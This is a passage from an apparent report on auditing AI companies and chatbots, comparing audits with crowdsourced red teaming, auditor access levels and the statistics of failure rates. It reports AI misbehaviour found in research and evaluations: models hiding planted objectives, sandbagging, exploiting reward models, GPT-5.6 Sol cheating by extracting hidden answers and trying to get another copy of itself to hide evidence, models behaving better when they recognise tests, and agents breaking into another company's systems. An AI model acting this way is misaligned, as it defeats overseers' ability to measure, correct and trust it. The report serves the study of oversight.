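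Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe the review as based mainly on Anthropic's answers to the checklist rather than on direct inspection of sensitive evidence. This is slightly harsh, since METR read internal documents and test data, but it is accurate about how the company had trained the model. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the review combines access to an unredacted safety argument, a feature of AAL-2, with dependence on the company's word, a feature of AAL-1.

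METR has reviewed later reports in a similar way. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed the version of Anthropic's sabotage report dated 11 February, then a revised version received on 3 March, and promised a further update if the public text changed in ways that affected its opinion. According to METR (2026), Anthropic shared five passages redacted from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions for this review. In May, METR (2026) published a review of a single section of another Anthropic report, on the risks of automated research, and stated that it covered only that section. Each opinion applies to a particular text, so a reader still has to find out whether the model and its safeguards have changed since Anthropic wrote it.

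### What the public expects and what auditors promise

A clean audit does not rule out fraud, although the public believes it does. Reasonable assurance means high confidence, not certainty, and Brundage and colleagues concede that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

An audit can miss deliberate falsification, partly because the auditor checks only a sample of the records. Suppose the chatbot company has falsified the response times for 50 of its 5,000 alerts, and the auditor checks 60 at random. There is about a 55% chance (0.99^60) that the sample contains none of the false records. A larger sample would help, but a well-made forgery may pass even when the auditor examines it. Honest mistakes are easier to find because nobody is trying to hide them.

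The expectations gap could be wider for AI than for finance. Brundage and colleagues call an AAL-1 engagement an audit, though they admit it wouldn't count as one under some standards in other fields. Readers who expect too much from a financial audit will expect at least as much from an "AI audit" that took three weeks and relied on the company's word. "Review", the term METR chose, would be a more accurate name for this work. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also warns that its pilot with several companies "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

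Brundage and colleagues see two honest ways to deal with the possibility that a company deceives its auditors. Auditors can state that they did not try to rule out deception, or they can get unusually deep access, test much harder and rely on strong penalties for companies that mislead them. The first option is cheap and available now, but it depends on people reading that statement. Neither option would justify believing that an audited chatbot can't harm anyone.

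### What internal audit can add

Internal auditors can keep checking a company's product as it changes after an outside audit ends. They are usually employees who work separately from the product and safety teams and report to the board. Most listed companies and banks already have them, and Gomez and colleagues argue that AI companies should consider having them too. Internal auditors can work inside the company's secure systems, so the company doesn't have to send its secrets elsewhere, and they can check whether the company has fixed the faults in the last report.

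How often auditors should check depends on what they are checking. Gomez and colleagues judge that findings about a model go out of date fastest, because people keep inventing new attacks. Findings about monitoring and access controls last longer, and those about who may approve a release last longest. But the most durable evidence can also be the furthest from what happens in practice. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures but left a known software flaw unrepaired. At the chatbot company, an internal auditor might check the response to alerts every quarter and the release rules once a year, and do a quick review after a serious incident.

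Employees who audit their employer have a credibility problem. Gomez and colleagues mention the complaint about "marking one's own homework" and the danger that staff will audit safeguards they recently helped to design. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal auditors independent enough to reassure the public on their own. Gomez and colleagues favour having an internal chief auditor, who answers to the board, bring in outside specialists for particular jobs. The most sensitive material can then stay with internal staff, but the outside specialists have to trust the staff's account of whatever they can't see.

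## How the depth of access changes what an auditor can find

What a company lets an outside auditor see determines how much the auditor has to take on trust. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI law, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. In 2024, Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated and argued that a rigorous audit needs far more than outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published the same year, argues that every auditor should have at least output access, but that auditors probably seldom need access to everything. Researchers have since studied how much access auditors need by planting faults in models and asking auditors to find them.

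### Outputs only

An auditor with black-box access can send messages to the product and see how it replies. This kind of access costs little and exposes few of the company's secrets. The greater risk is to the auditor, because the test questions pass through the company's servers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives several reasons to start by testing a chatbot's outputs. A dangerous reply is itself evidence of a problem, while training data full of flattering answers is less conclusive because the company can say that later training corrected the problem. Auditors can also use the same test on different companies' chatbots, however they were built, and repeat it after every update. They can test a chatbot before its release and see how it responds to invented situations that haven't happened yet.

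The paper treats an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, which starts from an assumption and rejects it only if the evidence would be very unlikely were the assumption true. The assumption works like a legal presumption, putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. Suppose a regulator requires that a chatbot mishandle fewer than 1% of conversations about self-harm, and an auditor runs 100 such conversations without finding a failure. The company passes if the law presumes compliance, but not if it presumes noncompliance, because a chatbot that fails 1% of the time would get through 100 conversations without a failure about 37% of the time. With 500 clean conversations, that chance falls to 0.7%, and the company passes under either presumption. The same reasoning helps determine how much access an auditor needs. If settling the question would take more conversations than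 an auditor can practically run, the auditor needs another kind of evidence.

The paper concedes that an auditor can't tell from outputs what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that outputs may not give a court the evidence it needs. Casper and colleagues add that the auditor's choice of messages biases the result, and that a company that knows the test can correct the replies to those messages without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the chatbot to explain itself doesn't help much, because a language model's explanation often doesn't match the process that produced its answer. An auditor who finds a bad reply by testing outputs alone can tell the company little about how to fix the cause.

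Both papers recommend that auditors test outputs, and acknowledge that outputs are sometimes not enough. They differ mainly on how often an auditor needs more access.

### Probabilities, reasoning text and disabled safeguards

An auditor who can see the probabilities of possible next words can tell how close the model came to giving a different reply. Suppose a chatbot fails to offer a crisis line in 1% of its replies to a message. An auditor who runs the message 50 times has about a 60% chance of never seeing this failure, while the probabilities may reveal it at once. Jones and colleagues used them for their faster forecasts of rare failures. Showing the probabilities takes the company little effort, but an attacker can also use them to guide a search for messages that break the safeguards.

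Users often see only a summary of a model's chain of thought, or none of it. The raw text can suggest why the chatbot gave a reply. If the chatbot left out the crisis line, the reasoning might mention a stored note that the user dislikes such lines, which would point the auditor to the memory feature. Companies may regard this text as a trade secret because it can reveal how they trained the model. It is also unreliable evidence if training has pushed the model to make its reasoning look innocent. METR uncovered this problem through its questions to Anthropic.

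With the safeguards switched off, an auditor can see what would happen if a filter failed or someone got around it. The company has to run a separate version for this, which anyone who stole the auditor's login could use for harm. That version's replies may also be worse than the public product's, so the auditor should test both and report both results.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, lets an auditor look for abilities the model has but doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. This matters most when a company lets customers fine-tune its model, or when thieves could copy the weights, because others could then undo the safety training too.

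An auditor might also fine-tune a model to reveal its own faults. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) proposes training a model to report its hidden objectives. The method doesn't require access to the model's internal states or its original training data.

Fine-tuning a model well takes code and settings that the developer may have spent weeks or months working out, so an auditor without the developer's help may do it badly and wrongly conclude that the model lacks an ability. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, which the auditor may mistake for an ability it already had. The fine-tuned model may also be more dangerous than the one the company sells, and somebody has to guard it and delete it afterwards.

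### Weights and internal states

White-box access can help an auditor build stronger attacks. An auditor who has the weights can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output, and use this to guide the search for inputs that produce harmful replies. The resulting attacks often look like gibberish, so a person typing messages would be unlikely to find them. Auditors don't always need the target's own weights for this. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers built several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using openly available models, then tried them on the closed ones.

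The other use is diagnosis, for which Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy. An auditor worries that a chatbot will give conservatives and liberals different answers to please them. Comparing replies can reveal pandering but can't rule it out, since the auditor may have asked the wrong questions. An auditor with access to the model's internal states can train a simple program, called a probe, to detect from those states whether the user has stated a political view. If no probe can do this, the model probably isn't using the information, and the probes' failure is stronger evidence against pandering than a set of even-handed replies.

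However, a probe may fail because it is a poor probe, and a successful one doesn't show that the chatbot panders. A good chatbot should detect some things about its users, such as distress, so the auditor would still have to find out how it uses that information.

Analysing a model's internals requires specialists, and nobody yet knows how to do it thoroughly for a whole large model. It also risks exposing the weights, which are usually the company's most valuable secret.

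### Training data, logs and documents

An auditor with access to company records can learn where a fault came from, how often it occurs in real use and what the company did about it. No test of GPT-4o's replies would have revealed that OpenAI had added thumbs-up ratings to its training signals, but a training document presumably would have. Casper and colleagues report that researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child abuse material that others had overlooked. Internal test results also help an auditor concentrate on what the company hasn't tried.

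Reading all this takes a long time. Conversation logs contain people's most private problems, and training records contain trade secrets.

### Experiments with planted faults

Auditors of a real chatbot never learn how many faults they missed. Researchers get around this by planting a fault in a model and checking whether auditors who haven't been told what it is can find it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. It used an exploitable reward model, a program that scores replies during training but has flaws that a model can learn to take advantage of. The resulting model pursued high scores instead of good answers, and further training taught it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective,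 and three found it. Asking the model about its objective didn't work, but tools that break a model's internal activity into recognisable features could help to find it.

The experiment shows that auditors can find a concealed objective, but it was too small to establish how often they would. Three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and all four attempts were on the same model. With so few teams, it is also hard to separate the effect of access from the effects of skill and luck.

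Human teams are expensive and can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so researchers have turned to automated auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours.

Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger test. They trained 56 versions of one open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained each version not to confess its behaviour. Half received a milder form of this training and half a stronger one.

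The behaviours included flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, and steering conversations towards emotional attachment, all of which matter for ordinary chatbots. An automated investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make up to ten guesses per run and succeeded if at least one was right.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
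| Chat, plus letting the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's side, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus writing the opening words of the reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus any one of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
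| Chat, plus an internal adjustment meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't need access to the model's internals. White-box tools, which do, raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training against confession. Part of the problem was that models adjusted for honesty often reported faults they didn't have, which the investigator wasted time pursuing. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

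In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they knew it. The best black-box methods let a smaller model guess the secret more than 90% of the time in two of three settings, and white-box methods helped less. In an earlier draft, white-box methods had looked unrealistically good in one setting because the narrow training data had left unusually clear traces inside the model. Their advantage shrank after the researchers added unrelated conversations to the training data.

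These results support starting with outputs. But the "black-box" access here includes writing the beginning of the chatbot's reply and making it continue raw text outside the chat format. Someone using a chatbot app usually can't do either, so an auditor would need the company to provide a special interface. The scores in *AuditBench* are also generous because they allow ten guesses. Every model had a planted fault, so the scores don't measure how often the investigator would report a fault in a sound model.

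### Where output tests failed

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners on sandbagging, where a model deliberately scores below its real ability. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and tried to mislead a second team that had to identify the two. The auditors had the weights and 160 working hours, but at first they couldn't train the models. They relied mainly on reading replies and varying prompts, and classified one of the five correctly. Most of their errors were false accusations, since they suspected all three honest models. The only model they declared fit for release was one that sandbagged.

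The auditors were then given another 80 hours and allowed to fine-tune the models. They classified two of five correctly, about as many as they would have by guessing at random. Fine-tuning was still useful. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, and later analysis indicated that the auditors would probably have classified two more models correctly if they had had time to use the method on them. But it also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training more for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

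The auditors would have given somewhat better answers if they had relied on probes of internal states, but they didn't trust the probes enough. More access helps only if the auditor knows how to interpret what it reveals.

Auditors do much better when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit methods on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide the sabotage. A person working with an automated agent caught all three sabotaging models and cleared both harmless ones.

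Training data proved more useful than outputs in a study of a very narrow fault. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician in particular circumstances and to behave normally otherwise. Five methods that used only the models' outputs detected nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about, and even then the best detection rate was 17%. Each method produced only 30 replies per model, so where a method detected nothing, its true detection rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three.

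Lamerton and Roger also had another model read 100 random conversations from the training data and rate how worrying each one was. When one conversation in eight was planted, the model gave its highest rating to seven, five of them planted, so it must have missed most of the planted ones. When about one in 32 was planted, it gave that rating to three, one of them planted. Even so, an auditor needs to find only one planted conversation to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more careful attacker could write training data that looks innocent.

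The most useful kind of access depends on the fault. Ordinary chat is often enough to find flattery, which appears in many replies, and the automated investigator in *AuditBench* reliably found it through chat. For rare or concealed faults, access to fine-tuning and training data has so far helped auditors more than access to the model's internals. But all these experiments used faults that researchers had planted. Faults that emerge gradually in ordinary training may leave fainter traces, or may be easier to find because nobody tried to hide them.

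### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

Extra access can't make up for a test that no longer works. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with more access than most outside testers get. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual safeguards, and the raw reasoning text. It also answered a questionnaire and shared information about internal incidents, on terms that let OpenAI review METR's post before publication.

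METR wanted to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts. If cheating counted as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR discarded the attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If cheating counted as success, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

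The auditor still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. This conclusion may well be right, but it was based on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that came from OpenAI itself.

The access was more useful for judging behaviour. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared these incidents, because this suggests that it would also notice worse ones. METR would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. An auditor would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell whether such a model was behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour, and a test before release doesn't provide that access.

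### When a model recognises a test

METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length about the test environment. Models can behave differently when their input looks like a test, and Taylor and colleagues cite several studies of this. A model could do so without any plan to deceive, for example if test conversations are tidier than real ones and training rewarded good behaviour mostly on tidy conversations.

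An auditor who sees only a chatbot's outputs has to infer its real behaviour from its behaviour in tests, so the findings are weaker if the chatbot can recognise a test. Suppose a chatbot mishandles 1% of real conversations about self-harm, but recognises nine out of ten test conversations and handles those perfectly. In 1,000 test conversations, the auditor should expect one failure instead of ten, and has about a 37% chance of seeing none. If the auditor saw none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3%, less than a third of the true rate. If the chatbot recognised every test and handled it perfectly, running more tests would not reveal the failures.

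A chatbot may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. More realistic tests reduce this problem, but an auditor who sees only outputs can't tell how well they worked. An auditor who can read the model's reasoning will sometimes find a remark that the conversation looks like a test, though the absence of one is only weak evidence that the model didn't notice. Probes of the model's internal activations may pick up signs of recognition that don't appear in the text. If the chatbot is already in use, auditors can avoid the problem by sampling past conversations, since those users weren't testing it, but no such conversations exist before release.

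### Giving access without giving away secrets

An auditor can study a model's internals without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the weights stay on the company's servers and the auditor sends analyses to run there. If the interface is flexible enough, the auditor can do almost everything that white-box access allows except copy the weights. In another version, the auditor develops the analyses on a mock model and mock data, and the company runs them on the real ones.

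Neither arrangement is fully secure, because some results would let a clever recipient reconstruct parts of the model. The company so needs to be able to refuse certain requests. But it could also refuse one because it fears the answer, so Casper and colleagues want a process for somebody else to settle such disputes.

Auditors can also work in a secure room at the company, which requires more travel and time but lets them investigate more freely. There is a precedent in nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit sites in person. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

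Financial auditors already handle secrets under confidentiality clauses, formal training and rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues point out that AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers, so employees may carry more secrets to a competitor than auditors would. They are less sure that, without a supporting law, a company could enforce its rules on visiting auditors as firmly as on its own staff.

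When material is too sensitive to share with an auditor, Brundage and colleagues propose that an AI system read it and give the auditor a summary or analysis. The auditor then has to trust that system, which is a problem if the audited company built it. A simpler program may be enough for some questions. To check how often a chatbot fails to show a crisis line, an auditor could write a program that searches the company's conversation logs and returns only totals. The auditor would still need to confirm that the logs were complete, but would read only a small sample of conversations, with names and other identifying details removed, to check the program's judgement.

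## What audits and crowdsourced red teaming can each establish

A contest and an audit can establish different things about the same chatbot. The table compares them on seven claims and divides audits into two kinds. An output-only auditor has black-box access. A deep auditor can also draw conversations from the company's logs, read its records, inspect its systems and question its staff.

| Claim | Contest | Output-only audit | Deep audit |
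|---|---|---|---|
| A given failure is possible | Yes, one confirmed example proves it | Yes, in the same way | Yes, and the example may come from a real conversation |
| It happens at a given rate in ordinary use | No | Only for the kinds of conversation the auditor wrote | Yes, from a random sample of real conversations |
| The tested safeguard is the one in production | Yes, if participants attack the live product; no, if they attack a copy | Partly, by comparing replies from the two versions | Yes, for the dates the auditor checks |
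| The company ran the tests it reports | No | No, though a rerun can make a reported result look implausible | Yes, unless the company falsified its records |
| The company fixed a reported flaw | Can show that it didn't | Can show that it didn't, or limit how often the flaw still occurs | Can also show what the company changed, and in which products |
| Unreleased systems inside the company have safeguards | No | No, unless the company opens them to the auditor | Yes, for the systems the auditor knows about |
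| An unforeseen kind of failure exists | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes, from complaints, logs and incident reports |

### Failures and how often they happen

One confirmed example proves that a failure is possible, however many attempts it took. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and distinguish it from measurement. No method in the table can prove that a failure is impossible.

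Contests have their clearest advantage in finding failures that nobody thought to look for. An auditor who decides in advance what evidence to collect will mostly learn about foreseen problems. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* repeats the common criticism that companies' own red teams favour the developer's categories of harm over those that users might describe, and that their members are too alike. An audit firm whose staff all trained in the same field could have the same weakness. Contests can lose their advantage by scoring only the set tasks. In its ARIA pilot, NIST (2025) asked red teamers whether they had produced harmful results outside the assigned scenario, which is an easy way to find unexpected failures.

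A contest can't measure how often a failure happens in ordinary use, because participants choose their messages to cause failures. Chouldechova and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, argue that an attack success rate is always an estimate of an underlying quantity, and that people should say what that quantity is before they compare rates. For a contest, that quantity is roughly the chance that the participants' attacks succeed. Recruiting more people makes the estimate more precise, but doesn't bring it closer to the failure rate among ordinary users.

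Even comparisons between attacks go wrong in this way. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for one method, which had 392 tries at each goal, and 31% for another, which had one. In their own experiment on a small open model, repeating plain requests up to 50 times got a harmful answer to 83% of them. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack techniques on the same model, though it used a different judge. Much of an attack's measured success may therefore come from repeated tries.

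An output-only auditor can write more realistic messages than a contestant would, but still has to guess what users write and how often.

### Claims about the company

A contest on the live product tests the safeguards that users actually get, which a contest on a copy or with the filters switched off does not. The live product may still behave differently a week later. Brundage and colleagues report that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside assessors access to check the new risks. An auditor with deep access can compare the tested settings with the production settings on particular dates and check the release records for changes in between.

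Only a company's records and staff can show whether it ran the tests it reports, and when. An outsider who reruns a test and gets the same score can't tell from that whether the company ran it before or after launch.

Contestants and auditors can both check a fix by trying the old attack again. Suppose a message used to make a chatbot omit the crisis line 30% of the time, and after the fix, all 20 reruns include it. If the company had only reduced the failure rate to 10%, that result would still happen about 12% of the time. The company may also have blocked only the exact wording, so somebody should try new versions of the message, and the person who found the flaw is often a good choice.

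Contestants can't attack a system they can't reach, such as an internal model or a special version for one customer. OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems during testing, and a contest on the public version of ChatGPT could hardly have revealed that risk beforehand. Even an auditor with deep access would have difficulty finding a system that the company hasn't mentioned. One approach is compute accounting, in which the auditor checks whether the company's known activities explain all the computing power it uses. A large unexplained remainder may indicate a hidden system or just poor bookkeeping. Brundage and colleagues consider this method technically hard, and expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to accept the company's figures without verifying them.

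### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company says that its crisis safeguard, which should offer help to users at risk, misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 relevant conversations. It holds a contest, and participants find 40 misses. Of these, 18 involved slang, 12 were in languages other than English, and 10 came late in a long role-play.

The contest shows that the safeguard misses some conversations and what kinds, so the company can start repairs immediately. But the company's claim could still be true, because we don't know whether the participants made 400 attempts or 40,000, and they were trying to make the safeguard fail.

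An auditor then draws 10,000 relevant conversations at random from the production logs and finds 25 misses, a rate of 0.25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16% to 0.37%. The whole interval lies above 0.1%, so the auditor rejects the claim. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, only about one sample in 20,000 would contain 25 or more misses. For a chatbot with a million relevant conversations a month, the interval corresponds to about 1,600 to 3,700 misses a month.

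The interval accounts only for random sampling error. Chouldechova and colleagues worry more about systematic errors, which a larger sample doesn't reduce. Several such errors could affect the auditor's result.

### What could be wrong with the auditor's figure

Nobody can read every conversation, so the auditor depends on software to select the relevant ones. OpenAI describes a trade-off between precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the software flags. The same trade-off applies to finding relevant conversations. Poor precision makes the safeguard look better than it is. If half of the 10,000 conversations are about sad novels, the 25 misses occurred in only 5,000 relevant conversations, and the rate is 0.5%, not 0.25%.

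Poor recall can be much worse, especially if the safeguard relies on the same software. Suppose the software recognises 800,000 of the million relevant conversations, and the safeguard misses 0.25% of those, or 2,000. The safeguard also misses half of the 200,000 that the software doesn't recognise, or 100,000. The true rate is then about 10%, forty times the auditor's figure of 0.25%. The auditor could look for relevant conversations in a random sample of those the software didn't flag, but might have to read thousands to find one or two. A second detector that works differently would help. The contest transcripts would too, because the software that selected the sample may have missed the same slang as the safeguard.

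Labelling errors can reverse the conclusion. Let α be the true miss rate, t the share of real misses that the graders catch, and f the share of good replies that they wrongly mark as misses. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the rate the auditor should expect to measure:

measured rate = tα + f(1 − α)

Suppose the true rate is 0.05%, well within the company's claim, and the graders catch 90% of real misses but wrongly mark 0.2% of good replies as misses. The expected measured rate is then 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.2% × 99.95%, or about 0.245%, almost exactly what the auditor found. Nearly all the replies are good, so even a 0.2% error rate among them produces more false misses than there are real ones.

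The auditor can guard against this with little work by asking several clinicians to reread the 25 misses. If they decide that ten of the replies were acceptable, 15 misses remain and the interval becomes 0.08% to 0.25%. That includes the claimed limit, so the auditor can no longer say that the claim fails. Clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies disagreed often enough to make such a change plausible. Even on easier subjects, such as recipes and television spoilers, annotators in NIST's pilot chose "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 cases when deciding whether an application had broken its rules. Finding real misses that the graders overlooked takes far more work, because they could be anywhere among the other 9,975 conversations.

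The same graders may also be more accurate on one company's chatbot than on another's. Even with equal accuracy, measured failure rates can differ between systems that fail equally often. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge grades about 80% of each system's replies correctly. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge overlooks failures in one system and wrongly reports them in the other.

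The claim covers only misses, so a company could satisfy it by showing a crisis line in every conversation, which users would soon learn to ignore. NIST counts a violation when an application either releases prohibited information or withholds permitted information. The auditor in the example could likewise report how often the safeguard interrupts people who don't need it.

Reading 10,000 conversations between a chatbot and people in crisis is a serious intrusion. The company can remove names and places, but the reader may need the user's age or country to judge whether the reply was adequate. Software could do most of the reading, but it would make more labelling errors. If the company lets users delete their conversations, the logs will be incomplete, and users may be more likely to delete conversations about suicide than other conversations.

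Finally, the confidence interval means little if the company chose the sample, even if it didn't cheat. An engineer might export only conversations from the main app because they are easiest to get, and leave out those from the version for schools. The auditor should draw the conversations from a complete index and compare the index's total with independent traffic or billing records. Brundage and colleagues suggest random sampling of logs as one way to detect withheld information, though only for the highest levels of assurance. Random sampling would be worth doing at lower levels too, at least for a claim about a rate.

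### How different testers compare

NIST's pilot tested the same seven applications, submitted by five organisations, in three ways. Assessors ran a short script of prompts, red teamers tried to break the rules, and ordinary users chatted until they felt they had the information they needed. NIST intended the tests with ordinary users to show what content people actually encounter, and how often and for whom it does good or harm. The table gives example risk scores out of ten (higher is worse). NIST warns against comparing one application with another, so the scores are comparable only within each row.

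| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teamers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each method produced the highest, or worst, score for one application. Scripted prompts alone would have found almost no problems with the travel planner, and red teaming alone would have missed most of the problems with the meal planner. But the scripts contained only three to eight prompts, so their scores depend heavily on which prompts NIST chose. The scores from red teamers and ordinary users also include the testers' own opinions. Professional annotators gave the television guide almost the same score in both kinds of test, but the ordinary users' low opinion of it raised their total.

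Crowdsourced red teaming can't easily replace real conversations for testing the crisis safeguard. NIST could ask ordinary people to plan a meal, but no one can ethically ask recruits to be suicidal to see whether a chatbot helps.

Automated attackers are the main alternative to human ones. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 security puzzles hosted by their company, Dreadnode. People who used some automation on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Those who used only automation succeeded more often (76.9%) than those who mixed it with manual work (63.1%). On some puzzles that needed a creative idea, people who succeeded by hand were about five times faster.

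The users chose their own methods, however, and those who can write an attack program may be more skilled or more determined than the rest. Mulla and colleagues also classified every session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, which could include sessions where a very persistent person worked by hand. The gap in success rates may therefore partly reflect differences between the users.

In a smaller comparison, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that an automated search succeeded in 69% of 29 scenarios. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one did better, at 75%, and two did worse. The people didn't put equal effort into every scenario, so this wasn't a fair comparison either.

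*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that experts find valuable failures but test only a small part of what users could type, and that others can't easily reproduce their work. The paper's automated system detects failures with 89% accuracy, which is good enough for discovering them because a person can check each one. But it couldn't reliably measure a miss rate of 0.1%, because its mistakes would vastly outnumber the misses.

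People also have to decide what the automated attacker should look for. CSET observes that testing tools are good at running the same prompt many times, but can't show which kinds of failure matter. None of these comparisons involved a professional team and an open crowd with the same product, time and money, so it remains unclear which would find more problems.

### Whether a shallow audit is worse than a good contest

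Suppose the auditor of the crisis safeguard had only three weeks and access to the public app, wrote 500 test conversations, and found no misses. By the rule of three, the miss rate could still be as high as 0.6%, six times the company's limit, and that bound applies only to conversations like the auditor's. The contest produced 40 real misses, with transcripts that other experts can check. The company could also quote the auditor's published opinion in its advertising as if it certified the safeguard, which it could not do with a list of 40 failures.

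The objection is right about audits in which the auditor has no more access than a contestant. A well-run contest will probably find more faults than such an audit, and it may cost less. The largest prize fund among the contests described earlier was smaller than the estimated price of a lowest-level audit, though the organisers also had to pay for staff, judging and computing.

It is wrong about brief audits that examine the company. By questioning Anthropic, METR exposed a mistake about training that no crowd could have found by talking to the chatbot.

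Contests can also make a chatbot seem safer than it is. A company could announce that 2,000 hackers had failed to break its chatbot and omit that each had less than an hour to try. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of red-teaming practice, found no consensus on the scope of red teaming or how to assess the results. It argues that presenting red teaming as the answer to every regulatory concern about model safety "verges on security theater".

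A contest with published transcripts is often a better use of money than a shallow audit when the claim is about behaviour that anyone can test through the app. But even a very good contest is the wrong method for testing claims about how often a behaviour occurs or about the company's conduct.

### Using the two together

Red-teaming contestants and auditors each have information that the other needs. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) recommends combining red teaming with other stress tests, security assessments and evidence of actual users' experience.

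A contestant can run one kind of message many times and estimate how often it defeats the safeguard. An auditor with access to the logs can find out how often users send such messages. Multiplying the two figures gives that kind of message's contribution to the overall miss rate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that slang defeats the safeguard 30% of the time and appears in 1 in 500 relevant conversations, while long role-plays defeat it 80% of the time but appear in only 1 in 100,000. Slang then causes about 600 misses per million relevant conversations, and role-plays cause about eight. The role-plays would look worse in the contest, but the company should fix the slang problem first. The estimate is rough, because users may not phrase things as the contestants did.

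If the contest leads an auditor to search the logs for slang, the auditor must keep those conversations separate from the random sample. Adding them would raise the measured miss rate because the auditor was looking for misses.

Auditors' findings from the logs can also guide the contest. An auditor might notice that the safeguard misses people who say they are worried about "a friend" when they mean themselves. The organisers could base a contest task on this fault, using invented characters so that no private conversation leaves the company. Participants could then look for the same fault in other languages.

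The overlap between the two sets of findings can be used to estimate roughly how much both have missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. Suppose contestants find 20 kinds of failure and auditors, working separately, find 15, including six of the contestants' 20, or 30%. If the auditors also found about 30% of all the kinds that exist, the total is about 15 ÷ 0.3 = 50. Together the two groups have found 29, which leaves about 21 unknown. The true total is probably higher, because easily noticed failures tend to appear on both lists.

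Auditors can also check the contest itself, including whether the company tightened its filters for the event, whether every accepted report reached an engineer, and whether the repairs went into all the company's products. After the audit, a crowd can look for evidence that the auditor's opinion is out of date. A standing reward for showing that one of the opinion's conditions no longer holds would recruit people who use the chatbot every day to do this between the auditor's visits.

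## Who pays and chooses the auditor

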